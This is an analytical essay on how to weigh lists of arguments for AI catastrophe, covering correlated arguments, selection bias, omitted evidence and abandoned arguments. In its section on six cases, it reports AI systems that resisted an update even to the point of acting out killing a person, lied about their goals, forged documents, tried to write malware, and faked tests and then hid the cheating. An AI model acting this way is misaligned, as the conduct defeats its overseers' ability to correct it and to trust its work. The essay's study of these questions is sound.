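Suppose a reader starts at 5% and gives each of the six arguments a likelihood ratio of 3. If she treats them as independent, she ends at 97.5%. If she instead applies one ratio of 3 to the arguments about unintended goals as a group and another to the arguments about human failings as a group, she ends at 32.1%, even though her opinion of each argument hasn't changed.

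The lower figure is a little too low, because arguments with a shared premise can still have different weak points. Ngo records that Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano reject the idea of very fast, discontinuous improvement, on which the argument about maximisers relies. The prosaic alignment argument, which comes from Christiano himself, doesn't need that idea. Target loading also remains a problem even if someone finds a way to write down what humans value. Read in order, much of the list is a series of "even if" claims: even if people could specify the right goal, they couldn't install it; even if AI improves slowly, competition will stop them from correcting it; and even if they do correct it, no human is safe with that much power. Each addition rules out a way of avoiding catastrophe that an earlier argument left open, which is what Schupbach asks of new evidence, and it is most useful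 to a reader who was relying on that possibility.

The four arguments in the larger family share a premise, so an objection to that premise applies to all of them, however much they differ otherwise. A reliable method of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend would defeat all four. The arguments about human safety and misuse would survive, and an obedient AI might even make some kinds of misuse easier. These two families come closest to Swinburne's buckets, since each can withstand objections that defeat the other.

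The weak version of "large impacts" needs separate treatment because it supports the conclusion that AI safety deserves attention, which is the question Ngo's list addresses. An enormous change deserves attention even if it is likely to go well. Ngo credits Ben Garfinkel for pointing out that the argument also requires feasible ways to influence the outcome, which people may not have had during the industrial revolution. As evidence for catastrophe in particular, the weak version has a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

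Some critics are suspicious of a case because its arguments are so varied. According to *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ege Erdil of the AI company Mechanize contrasts the field with economics, where nearly everyone gives the same few reasons why tariffs usually do harm. The post responds that economists have a huge amount of data on tariffs. It adds that AI researchers a decade ago expected human-level AI to come from different methods, such as learning to play games, a new programming language or larger neural networks, and agreed only that computing power was growing and that intelligence could be reduced to computation. This response defends the conclusion well but does little to show that variety strengthens it, because most of the specific proposals added little support beyond what the researchers already agreed on.

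The post also reports that prominent researchers reject one another's arguments. Alex Turner, for instance, doesn't accept the distinction between inner and outer misalignment, which other researchers use to explain how an AI could end up with the wrong goals. If two arguments have premises that can't both be true, at most one of them is sound. Someone may still use them to cover two cases, such as fast and slow progress, but shouldn't multiply their ratios as if both were sound. The author treats the disagreement as a reason to be wary of very high probabilities, but not as much evidence against the danger.

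### Six cases of AI misbehaviour

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a list of observations in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their theory is that training leaves an AI with a tangle of strange drives that produce helpful behaviour only under ordinary conditions. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, a page of the supplement, describes an AI's present friendliness as the balancing point of many unknown mechanisms that push in different directions. An AI of this kind would usually act just like one that really wants to help, so Yudkowsky and Soares look at unusual situations. *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* lists six cases:

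1. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, forged legal documents, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware.
2. In a fictional scenario that Anthropic set up, nine of ten models from several companies acted out killing a person rather than accept an update.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming tasks by faking tests. One user caught it, received an apology, and then found it cheating in places that were harder to spot.
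4. xAI's Grok made violently antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler".
5. ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
6. Chatbots encouraged some users in delusions, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone who believes in "alien drives" should expect misbehaviour of this sort, and that it counts against the AI companies' preferred theory that making AIs nice is easy. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) deny that any of the six examples supports the "alien drives" theory. They reply that people blackmail, cheat, flatter and hate, and that Hitler was a person, so all six fit a "human drives" theory better. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, whose stated long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy.

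The two sides compare "alien drives" with different alternative theories. Suppose someone thinks it is probably easy to make AIs nice and gives a low probability to each of the two other theories. Suppose also, using invented figures, that each kind of misbehaviour has a 10% chance of appearing if it is easy to make AIs nice and a 50% chance if either of the other theories is true.

| | Easy to make nice | Human drives | Alien drives |
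|---|---|---|---|
| Before any cases | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| After one case | 64% | 18% | 18% |
| After six independent cases | 0.06% | 50% | 50% |

Six cases almost eliminate the first theory and leave the other two equally probable. A hundred more would not separate those two, just as watching more pollen would not have helped Brown, because each case is equally likely under alien drives and human drives. Suppose instead that each case fits human drives slightly better, with a 60% chance under human drives and 50% under alien drives. Then "alien drives" ends at 25% and "human drives" at 75%. So Barnett and his co-authors are right that the list doesn't favour alien drives over human ones, but wrong that it gives alien drives no support. Even on these less favourable figures, someone who began by expecting niceness to be easy should now give alien drives five times as much credence as before.

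The table also makes the list look stronger than it is by treating the cases as independent. Flattery and the encouragement of delusions may well have one cause, and the first two cases both come from tests that tried to provoke misbehaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that Claude appears so often because Anthropic is the only company that sets up such experiments. When nine of ten models fail in one scenario, the failure is not a quirk of a single model. But if the scenario steers any language model towards that failure, running it on more models adds no new evidence.

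The 10% is also a problem. Barnett and colleagues stress that such behaviour is rare among the conversations that millions of people have with AIs every day. With that much use, a few terrible incidents of each kind are likely even if developers nearly always succeed. Evidence against the first theory would have to come from the rate of misbehaviour, which a list of incidents doesn't give. If incidents are evidence for alien drives, uneventful conversations must be evidence against such drives, even if each one counts for very little.

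Training may simply have rewarded the wrong behaviour, an explanation that requires neither human nor alien drives. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay recalls a 1998 experiment in which researchers taught a simulated cyclist to ride towards a target. They rewarded it for approaching but forgot to penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles. Faked tests and flattery fit the same pattern, because a faked test earns the reward for a passed one and users tend to approve of praise. This explanation also predicts differences between models. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, cites an August 2025 investigation by Tim Hua in which Kimi K2 encouraged delusions least. Its developers had trained it on tasks with checkable answers and on its own criticism, and not to flatter people. This comparison is only modest evidence because models differ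 in many other ways, but it bears on the cause more directly than another incident would.

### What would tell alien drives from human ones?

On the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares give a second, less famous list of behaviour that seems inhuman, whether or not it does harm. Conversations between language models drift into gibberish. GPT-5 produces terrible prose that other models rate as delightful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing Minecraft, kept walling players into a small box to "protect" them. Chatbots have described having hunger pangs and taking a holiday with an ex-wife.

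These items distinguish the theories better, though some do so more than others. We would expect a system that learned from human writing to mention hunger and ex-wives, whatever its drives. The prose and the Minecraft box are better evidence because both look like a preference that matches a human one in ordinary cases but differs from it in others, as the theory predicts. Barnett and his co-authors don't mention the prose or the box. They discuss only the strange behaviour that users produce with "jailbreaks", inputs designed to make a model ignore its rules. They grant that models act alien in those conditions, but answer that there is no reason to expect future superintelligent systems to operate among inputs chosen to make them fail.

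S.K., who defends Yudkowsky and Soares point by point on LessWrong, offers another candidate. One version of ChatGPT developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post its messages on Reddit, and two Claude models showed a similar fascination. S.K. calls this an alien drive that people struggle to explain. If it were five times as probable on the alien theory as on the human one, it alone would move someone from 50% on each theory to 83% on the alien one and 17% on the human one, which the six cases together could not do. The real ratio is probably lower, since human mystics have written plenty about spirals and the models were trained on that writing. S.K. also thinks the Grok case is less human than it looks. The instruction that allegedly set Grok off was only not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, and almost no ordinary person would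 respond to that by playing Hitler.

Some defenders use the word "alien" very broadly. One commenter on the Forum copy describes even Hitler as a somewhat alien kind of evil, grounded in human experience but morally incomprehensible to many people. In that sense, an AI could have both alien and human drives, and no observation could favour one over the other.

The supplement, online before the essay, gives a different answer. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* compares the characters that a language model plays to masks, and argues that the machinery choosing the mask is what matters. *Doesn’t the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?* suggests that a jailbreak changes the character but not the underlying drive to play characters. So Grok's behaviour could look human and still come from something inhuman. This answer protects the theory but weakens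 the list of arguments for it, because if human-looking behaviour is only a mask, Grok's Nazi persona reveals as little about the machinery as ChatGPT's friendly one does, and is not evidence for either side. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to accepting this when they call language models "noisy sources of evidence". Their main reason for expecting alien drives was always an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced people who use birth control.

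Other defenders argue that the distinction matters less than both sides think. Barnett and his co-authors reason that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept AIs that are morally similar to humans. S.K. replies that aligning an AI with human drives might be no easier than keeping Germans from supporting the Nazis. A commenter on the Forum copy calls alien preferences a red herring, because a single person who became superintelligent would also be dangerous. Someone else replies that this is a different argument from the book's and should be assessed separately.

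If the commenter is right, the six cases matter again, because they count against easy niceness whichever rival hypothesis is true. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 80% with alien drives and 1% if niceness is easy. With the table's figures, the six cases raise the overall chance from 5% to 45% if human drives carry a 10% risk, and from 8% to 70% if they carry a 60% risk. The commenter's version adds the premise that one person or one AI could become more powerful than everyone else combined. Another participant in the discussion put the chance of that within ten years below 0.001%, but called the figure just a guess.

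Alien drives don't guarantee catastrophe either. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joseph Carlsmith considers whether people could rely on an AI with strange motivations to turn down chances to seize power. He thinks relying on this would be extremely dangerous, but he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that it might work. A reader could therefore accept all six cases as proof of alien drives and still be unsure how likely catastrophe is.

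## What does a long list show if its authors were looking for support?

A list of arguments can mislead even if every item on it is accurate, because of how people found the items. People who believe a conclusion usually spend more time on it than people who don't, find more arguments for it, and publish and repeat those arguments more often. This *selection of arguments* can happen without anyone lying or deliberately ignoring an objection. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, picked their six cases of AI misbehaviour to illustrate a theory, and few people who doubt the theory have a similar reason to collect cases of AI behaving well.

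### Why people who know the whole case tend to believe it

People who worry about AI often complain that their critics haven't studied the arguments. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of why people dismiss the danger, says that many commentators seem completely unaware of the literature and that most expert AI researchers are not experts in AI safety. This may well be true, but the economist Philip Trammell has explained why believers in almost any unusual claim could make the same complaint, whether or not the claim is true. The LessWrong contributor Noosphere89 quotes his explanation and relates it to AI risk in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (2025).

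Trammell starts with someone who comes across an uncommon claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money. How convincing she finds an argument depends partly on its real strength and partly on chance. She stops if the first round of arguments doesn't impress her. Otherwise, she tells a believer her remaining objections, and the believer answers with a second round. This repeats until she loses interest or runs out of objections. So only people who found the earlier arguments convincing hear the later ones.

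Suppose 1,000 people start hearing a ten-step case for a claim, each step convinces 85% of those who hear it, and the rest stop listening. Then, whether the claim is true or false, 232 people reach the tenth step and 197 accept it, so 85% of the people who hear the whole case believe it. If all 1,000 listened to the end, the same 197 would accept every step, but they would be only 20% of those who heard the whole case.

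The believers in this example also have a good answer to each sceptic. The 803 people who left did so at ten different steps, and 85% of the people who heard the argument at each step found it convincing. So a believer can correctly tell any sceptic that most people who know the reply to her objection think she is wrong.

This makes surveys of experts hard to interpret. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the least concerned of its 111 experts were also the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety. About 63% of the experts had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. Learning about such ideas may make people worry, or people who found the first arguments weak may have had little reason to learn the vocabulary. A survey that measures familiarity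 and concern at the same time can't separate these explanations. Only about a tenth of the people invited took part, which may have added another selection effect.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) compared people's opinions before and after they heard the arguments. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% became more concerned and nobody became less concerned. Among self-described experts, everyone whose level of concern changed became less concerned. The newcomers' response suggests that the arguments persuade some people, rather than only filtering out those who disagree. But the audience had chosen to come. After the event, 96% at least somewhat agreed that AI risk should be a global priority, compared with roughly 40% in a survey of Harvard undergraduates. A better test would present the whole case to people who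 hadn't shown any interest in it. AI Impacts' poll of the American public came closer, but each participant read only one argument.

A reader, Raemon, replied to Noosphere89 that the problem was not that critics had failed to engage. Raemon had read responses to the arguments for AI risk for about four years, including Robin Hanson's, and became more worried because they didn't seem to address the main points. Raemon's experience is better evidence than a count of believers, because a good response could have changed Raemon's mind. But it is weaker than it looks if the people most able to find the flaws left early and never learned which points were the main ones. Noosphere89 agrees that bad criticism is some evidence for a claim, but thinks this selection limits how much anyone can learn from it.

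Another commentator, 1a3orn, points out that a weak early step can protect the later ones from criticism. If the first step in the example convinced only 10% of people, 100 of them would hear the second instead of 850, so far fewer potential critics would hear the rest of the case. 1a3orn compares this to email fraud, in which an implausible opening puts off the people who would have seen through the rest. A belief system can have this structure without anyone designing it, because those that happen to have it will face fewer objections and tend to survive.

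Trammell's model doesn't show that the believers are wrong. Noosphere89 adds that if a few people are far better than everyone else at some subject, a small group may be right about it while most outsiders can't follow the argument. That group would look to outsiders much like one that had fooled itself.

### Who searches for the other side?

In 2023, the Samotsvety forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at around 10% applied Trammell's model to AI risk. The forecaster wrote that a small, intelligent community had spent a great deal of time producing convincing arguments for the danger, and that no community had spent as much time looking for arguments against it. Some believers say that every newcomer has a different objection, and that they can persuade people only by answering each person individually. The forecaster would prefer to weigh all the objections together. If any one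 of ten objections would be enough to defeat the case, and each reply has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten replies are right is only 35%, even though each reply is probably right on its own.

One of the forecaster's colleagues compared the field to Christian apologetics, the reasoned defence of Christianity. Apologists, Marxists and libertarians probably all feel that they are winning the argument, because they have written answers to the common objections and their opponents don't know those answers. Far more people work full time defending Christianity than attacking it, so even a fair-minded reader will find more developed arguments for Christianity than against it. Theists are much more common among philosophers of religion than among philosophers in general. This could be because the arguments persuade those who study them, or because people who already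 believe choose to study them.

The colleague thinks something similar happens with AI. A neuroscientist or engineer who finds the case absurd will usually go back to other work. If asked why, this person will give some quick reasons, and the AI safety community will have good replies. The same person might produce a much stronger case after several years of full-time work, but few people would devote years to refuting an idea they consider silly. The colleague admits that the comparison can't settle whether the danger is real, because defenders of evolution also have long lists of answers to creationists, and a correct scientific theory may at first have only a few enthusiasts working on it.

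An employee of MIRI, Soares's organisation, answered that selection is real but matters much less than this suggests. It affects every widespread claim to some extent. People presumably assert twelve-syllable sentences slightly less often than eleven-syllable ones, but anyone can still judge whether a twelve-syllable sentence is true. When a debate has gone on for decades and both sides have advocates, selection usually means that a reader needs a few more minutes to look up the counterarguments, not that they have to remain uncertain however strong the arguments seem.

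The employee also doubts that selection favours pessimism. Machine learning is a much larger field than AI safety, outsiders naturally defer to its researchers, and those researchers have financial and social reasons to say that their work is safe. Academics risk their reputations if they sound alarmist. MIRI set out to build AGI as quickly as possible and became worried only after a few years, even though its social circle was enthusiastic about technology. Its first big donor later stopped giving because he found it too gloomy. If incentives had determined MIRI's opinions, it should have been optimistic.

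The employee also thinks that a count of someone's arguments can't show bias by itself, because a person who thinks the evidence is one-sided ought to publish a one-sided list. Some readers will distrust an author who gives mostly arguments for danger, and will doubt that an author who gives equal numbers on both sides is really worried, so neither author could persuade them. Readers need some reason besides the count to think that an author's search was biased. Even if one side has searched ten times as hard, this matters less once people have found a thousand arguments than when they have found ten, because fewer remain to be found.

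The forecaster replied that MIRI pays people to communicate its research, while no equivalent institute pays anyone to argue that MIRI is wrong. The employee pointed to a long list of reasons for hope that he had written himself. Another reader answered that one post counts for little against everything MIRI has published about the danger. The forecaster added that the problem need not lie with any individual, just as it doesn't take a conspiracy to explain why medieval philosophers wrote so many proofs of God.

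The complaint about a lack of paid opposition is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2023. The founders of Mechanize published a long critique of Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025. They have a commercial interest in automation, but criticising the case for catastrophe is a sideline for their company. A single researcher wrote the reply to AI Impacts' ten arguments. The sceptics therefore have capable and sometimes well-funded authors, but they still seem to lack a counterpart to MIRI, whose staff have spent two decades developing the opposing case. This supports the forecaster's claim about sustained effort more than it supports the idea that nobody with money or influence disagrees.

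### Length means little without the search behind it

Suppose that people who look for support for a true conclusion find an average of two plausible arguments a year, while people who look for support for a false one find an average of one. (These rates are invented. A year here means a year of one person's full-time effort, so ten people searching for one year count as ten years.) After ten years, a reader should expect about twenty arguments if the conclusion is true and about ten if it is false. If the arguments turn up independently and at a steady rate, a list of *n* arguments after *T* years has a likelihood ratio of

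2ⁿ × e⁻ᵀ,

where e is about 2.718. Each argument doubles the odds that the conclusion is true, and each year of searching divides them by e.

A list of 12 arguments after ten years of searching has a likelihood ratio of 0.19, so it is about five times as probable if the conclusion is false as if it is true. A list of 20 is 48 times as probable if the conclusion is true, and a list of about 14 is equally probable either way. A reader who sees 12 plausible arguments for a conclusion, and none against it, should therefore become less confident of it, because ten years of searching would probably have produced more arguments if it were true.

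The same twenty arguments can support either side, depending on how long people searched for them:

| Years of search that produced 20 arguments | Likelihood ratio | Credence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,065 | 99.99% |
| 10 | 48 | 98% |
| 14 | 0.87 | 47% |
| 20 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

Readers rarely know how much searching went into a list. If a reader thinks that ten and twenty years of searching are equally likely, and that the amount of searching was unrelated to whether the conclusion is true, the ratio for twenty arguments is 0.98, so the list gives that reader almost no evidence about the conclusion.

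The model can include arguments against the conclusion by giving them the opposite rates, one a year if the conclusion is true and two a year if it is false. If both sides search for equally long, the search time cancels out and only the difference between the two counts matters. If they don't, the longer list can belong to the wrong side, which is the forecaster's worry about AI risk. Suppose believers find twenty arguments in twenty years while sceptics find two in one year. The believers have ten times as many arguments, but both rates are the ones expected if the conclusion is false, and the combined evidence is nearly 700 times as probable if it is false as if it is true.

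These figures are far too extreme to apply directly to real lists. They assume that true conclusions attract plausible arguments at twice the rate of false ones. If the rates were 1.2 and 1 a year instead, twenty arguments after ten years would have a ratio of only 5. If clever people could find plausible arguments for anything at the same speed, the number of arguments would not be evidence of whether the conclusion is true. Real arguments also overlap, so twenty entries may represent only a few discoveries.

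It's also doubtful that people keep finding arguments at a steady rate, and the MIRI employee has a good point here. If a conclusion has a limited number of plausible arguments and both sides have found nearly all of theirs, further searching hardly lengthens either list, and unequal effort stops mattering. The debate about AI probably hasn't reached that stage, since each new generation of AI systems gives both sides more behaviour to argue about. But many of the older, more abstract arguments have had critics for a long time, so selection should distort the balance less among those.

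### What an advocate leaves out

Readers who can't observe the search may still learn something from what a list omits. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but can't lie about them. Suppose the only relevant fact is a quality score from 1 to 10. A salesman whose product scores 10 will announce it. Buyers who know this will take silence to mean 9 or less, so a salesman with a 9 will announce his score as well. The same reasoning applies to an 8, and so on down. Buyers therefore treat silence as the worst possible news, and the salesman does best to disclose everything.

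This works only if the buyer can tell that the salesman is withholding something. As Milgrom notes, the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Readers of a list of arguments can't verify this, because they don't know which considerations its author thought of and left out.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that none of the others is better than the weakest he presented. Likewise, someone who reads an advocate's ten best arguments should assume that the eleventh is no stronger than the weakest of the ten. How much the chosen items prove depends on how many there were to choose from. Suppose 80% of customers like a good product and 40% like a bad one. If there are only three customers and all three give favourable reviews, the likelihood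 ratio is 8 in favour of the product being good. If the salesman picked the three best reviews out of twenty, the ratio is almost exactly 1, because even a bad product will almost certainly satisfy at least three customers in twenty.

Unlike this salesman, most advocates have to search for their evidence and decide as they go whether to continue. *Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) models an advocate who searches in private, spends time or money on each attempt and can hide the failures. A long enough list can still persuade a careful decision maker, because an advocate whose claim is false will fail more often and will tend to give up before the list is long enough. But an advocate who has more to gain, or who can search more easily, will persist for longer, so the decision maker should demand more arguments from that person, even if the same list would convince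 her coming from someone else. If she can consider only a limited number of arguments, an advocate with enough at stake can't persuade her at all.

Both sides of the AI debate include people with a lot at stake. Someone who believes human survival depends on convincing the public will keep searching for arguments after many failures, and so will a company whose revenue depends on public confidence. On this model, readers should expect longer or better lists from both than from someone who doesn't care about the answer.

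Including some points for the other side doesn't prove that an advocate searched fairly. In the model in *Strategic argumentation* (Dziuda, 2011), a biased expert always discloses some arguments against the option he prefers, which makes him harder to distinguish from an honest expert. The decision maker isn't swayed by those arguments. The MIRI employee thought his list of reasons for hope was meaningful evidence that he wasn't filtering his arguments. It is some evidence, but weaker than he supposed for a reader who already suspected bias.

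### When the best argument is weak

A favourable statement can even count against someone because of what it leaves out. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, showed 95 Cardiff University students a university application from James, a fictional pupil who wanted to study mathematics. The students rated whether he should get a place, read a reference and rated him again. Some read only his maths teacher's remark that he was punctual and always did his best to look smart, and their ratings fell. Others read the remark after the teacher's praise for his mathematical ability, and it raised their ratings. When the same remark came alone from a tutor who met James once a term, it had no reliable effect.

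The same researchers explain in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (2013) that people draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. Suppose a maths teacher would fail to mention James's ability 10% of the time if he were good at maths and 60% of the time if he weren't. The omission has a likelihood ratio of 1/6 for his being good at maths, which easily outweighs the slight evidence in his favour from being punctual. A tutor who knows nothing about James's maths would leave it out either way, so the tutor's silence has a ratio of about 1. In a later experiment, the psychologist Barnett and colleagues found that weak evidence reliably backfired only among people who expected the speaker to present the strongest evidence available.

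The quality of the best argument on a list can matter more than the number of arguments. If well-informed advocates have searched for twenty years and their strongest argument is still mediocre, that is evidence against the conclusion to the extent that they would have been more likely to find a strong argument if the conclusion were true than if it were false. Suppose they would find one in 90% of cases if the conclusion were true and in 10% if it were false. Failing to find one would then be nine times as likely if the conclusion were false. If the figures were 10% and 1%, it would be only 1.1 times as likely, and the failure would hardly matter.

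AI catastrophe may be closer to the second case. Direct evidence about an unprecedented event would be scarce even if the event were likely, which also limits what readers can infer when optimists fail to produce a decisive argument for safety. The inference is stronger for claims that people can test now. If a tendency would show up clearly in existing AI systems, but researchers who expect it have looked hard and can offer only ambiguous examples, those examples may lower a reader's confidence that the tendency exists. An author may also have left out the best argument because it was too technical for the intended audience. Its absence would then be more like the tutor's silence than the teacher's.

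### Checking the arguments directly

How people found an argument doesn't affect whether its conclusion follows from its premises. If a paid advocate finds a proof after a hundred failed attempts, a reader who has checked every step can ignore the failures. The forecaster accepts this and would still be swayed by experiments, mathematical proofs and very compelling arguments, but much less by weak or fuzzy ones.

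Many readers can't carry out such a check. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, discusses unorthodox theories about the early Bronze Age. It argues that a reader who would find false arguments about the period as convincing as true ones gets no evidence from being convinced and should keep his original opinion. In the terms used here, someone who would accept 90% of arguments for true claims and 90% of arguments for false ones gets a likelihood ratio of 1 from each argument he accepts. If study lowers his acceptance rate for false claims to 30%, the ratio rises to 3. The essay's author applies the rule mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in unfamiliar fields and otherwise trusts his own reasoning.

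Checking can therefore make a short list more informative than a long one. Suppose it eliminates three quarters of the plausible arguments for a true conclusion and nine tenths of those for a false one. The rate in the search model then falls from 2 arguments a year to 0.5 if the conclusion is true, and from 1 to 0.1 if it is false. After ten years, five arguments that pass the check have a likelihood ratio of 57, compared with 48 for twenty unchecked ones. If only two passed, the ratio would be 0.46, which counts slightly against the conclusion.

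Careful checking doesn't remove selection from every kind of argument. Confirming all six of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, for instance, would not reveal the rate of misbehaviour. Expert opinion has the same problem. If "expert" means someone who stayed in the field after hearing the first arguments, an accurate report of what experts believe covers only people who have passed through Trammell's filter. A purely deductive argument avoids the problem, since everything it relies on is in its premises.

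The forecaster expected the same selection to affect responses to the critique. Writing it had taken a few days, and a whole community could easily spend several weeks arguing against it. The number of rebuttals would then mainly show that the community was large and interested, and a reader would have to check whether any of them answered the critique.

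## Should a new argument added after a rebuttal lower confidence?

The order in which arguments appear may also be evidence of how people found them. Richard Ngo warned about fields that keep their conclusions while their reasons change, which led to a 2019 exchange with Wei Dai about when such changes should lower confidence.

### Changed reasons, same conclusion

In his first version of the warning, Ngo wrote about "your conclusions" and "your reasons". Dai thought this unfair to Yudkowsky, Bostrom and other early researchers, and gave examples of supposedly newer concerns in their early work. Yudkowsky had proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Dai said this idea took the human safety problem seriously. In the still older "SysOp Scenario", an AI would in effect replace the laws of physics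 with safer rules, removing some of the vulnerabilities in Ngo's argument about misuse. Early researchers also wanted a "singleton", a single agent controlling the world, partly because they feared that competition among many AIs would end badly. Dai suggested that people had perhaps explained these concerns less clearly than the danger of maximisers, or emphasised them less.

Ngo apologised and reworded the warning in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* so that it referred to "a field". He also listed the changes he had in mind. Researchers had become more worried about target loading. They talked less about an AI that rewrites itself and more about growing computing power, and more of them expected gradual progress. They considered prosaic alignment more important, but also easier to make progress on. Critics had also attacked the claim that an advanced AI would necessarily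 behave like a relentless maximiser. (Adamczewski, in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, also documents a move away from the early arguments.) Ngo warned that he was a newcomer and might have the history wrong. He offered three explanations, and doubted that any one of them accounted for most of the changes:

- New people joined the field because of the original arguments, then came to disagree with them and developed their own.
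- Some of the original authors changed their minds.
- Readers had misunderstood the original authors, or those authors had stressed some of their beliefs at the expense of others, so only the emphasis changed.

Ngo thought none of these reflected badly on anyone, but that if newcomers had brought new reasons or authors had changed their minds, that would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety.

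An author's change of mind is probably stronger evidence than a newcomer's. People who built an argument have the most reason to keep it, so if they give it up, it probably had a real flaw. It is harder to know what to conclude when newcomers reject the argument that recruited them. Some may have found a better one, but those who found nothing better have probably left, so the people who remain would have new reasons whether or not the danger is real.

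Readers can check older writings to see whether an argument is new or has only been given more emphasis. If it was in print before the rebuttal, nobody invented it to replace the refuted argument. Dai's examples pass this test, although a proposal for a safe AI shows only that its author had thought about a problem, not that the problem was a main reason for worry. Under Dai's defence, though, someone who had already counted the human safety problem as a reason for concern can't count it again when it becomes prominent, so it doesn't make up for the refuted argument.

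Other participants suggested explanations in which nobody had abandoned an argument. One commenter on *A shift in arguments for AI risk* thought the boundaries of the AI risk community might have moved. Some people in 2010 surely thought the main danger was bad people using AI, but they may not have counted as part of the community then.

Another participant in the exchange between Ngo and Dai pointed to new evidence from successes with narrow AI systems, which had made it easier to believe that people could directly build every mental ability an AI would need to take over the world. If an AI needed 500 separate abilities, people would be unlikely to build them all directly, so the argument would need an extra mechanism, such as an AI that improves itself. It would not need one if five abilities were enough. On this account, researchers talked less about self-improvement because their argument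 no longer depended on it.

### How much change is too much?

Dai objected that some newcomers would disagree and some authors would change their minds even in a field that really was important. These changes should count against the field only if there were more of them than one would expect in an important field. Ngo replied that the expected amount "is not a special point". He had found more changes than he had thought there were, which lowered his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good", and so slightly lowered his confidence that AI safety was important.

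An example with invented figures shows how both can be right. Suppose that over ten years a field abandons an average of four of its main arguments if the danger is real and eight if it isn't. If it abandons them independently and at a steady rate, the likelihood ratio in favor of real danger after *n* abandoned arguments is e⁴ / 2ⁿ.

| Arguments abandoned | Likelihood ratio | Credence in the danger, starting from 50% |
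|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.6 | 93% |
| 4 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 6 | 0.85 | 46% |
| 8 | 0.21 | 18% |

Someone who knows nothing about the field's history and learns that it has abandoned four arguments should become more confident that the danger is real, because if it were not, the field would usually have abandoned more. But someone who thought the field had abandoned only two should drop from 93% to 77% confidence on learning this. Ngo was in the second position. Dai first took him to mean that people who had never considered the changes should become less confident as soon as they did, but agreed with him once he explained.

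Dai's original threshold was slightly too low. In this example, a real danger would produce fewer than five abandoned arguments on average, but seeing five still favours a real danger by 1.7 to 1. The number of abandoned arguments counts against a real danger only from about six, which lies between the two averages.

Dai thought the actual changes were no greater than one would expect in an important field. This is hard to check, because nobody seems to have counted how often people abandon their main arguments in fields that turn out to be right and in those that turn out to be wrong. Beth Barnes's comparison with nuclear weapons provides one case from a field that turned out to be right. Ngo adds that people in the 1930s could probably have given other credible reasons for worry that seem silly now only in hindsight. Suppose physicists had proved that a chain reaction could never grow much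 larger than anticipated, and an anti-nuclear movement had then talked mainly about accidental explosions. An observer could have accused the movement of changing its reasons to save its conclusion, but the weapons would still have been dangerous.

However, Barnes and Ngo already knew how nuclear weapons had turned out when they drew the parallel. A comparison with the researchers who raised the alarm about recombinant DNA and soon regretted it would be less favorable. The nuclear case shows that a worry can be justified even if it has outlasted some of the reasons for it, but not how often such worries are justified.

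### What a rebuttal takes away

Besides removing one route, a rebuttal may show that the author tends to overrate routes. The table shows how the total in the earlier example, 40.1% from ten independent routes at 5% each, changes after various rebuttals and additions.

| What happens to the list | Total |
|---|---|
| Critics refute one route | 37.0% |
| Critics refute five routes | 22.6% |
| Critics refute five, and the reader halves the other five to 2.5% each | 11.9% |
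| Critics refute five, and the author adds five new routes that deserve 5% each | 40.1% |
| Critics refute five, the reader halves the other five, and the author adds five new routes that deserve 2.5% each | 22.4% |

A new route can restore the total only on its own merits. If the author overrates routes by a factor of two, the reader should discount the new ones as well, and it would take about fifteen of them rather than five to bring the total back to about 40%.

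Adding a route to catastrophe can't by itself lower the total probability, because it doesn't make the other routes less likely. The rebuttal should already have lowered the reader's confidence, and the new route should raise it from there if it has any merit. A reader who ignored the rebuttal may lose confidence only when the new route appears, and then blame the new route. But if the new route is much worse than the one it replaces, the author has probably run out of good ones.

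Whether a reader should halve their confidence in the remaining routes depends on why the others failed. A critic who shows that an AI couldn't take over one kind of factory has said little about the rest of the list. But if five routes failed because the author assumed each time that nobody would notice an AI's preparations, the other five may well contain the same mistake.

The answer also depends on how many routes the critics tested. Suppose a careful author's routes survive serious criticism 90% of the time, a careless author's survive 50% of the time, and a reader initially considers both kinds of author equally likely. If critics test one route and refute it, the probability that the author is careful falls to 17%. If they test ten and refute only one, it rises to 98%. Readers who hear about the successful rebuttal but not the nine that failed will wrongly conclude that the author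 is probably careless.

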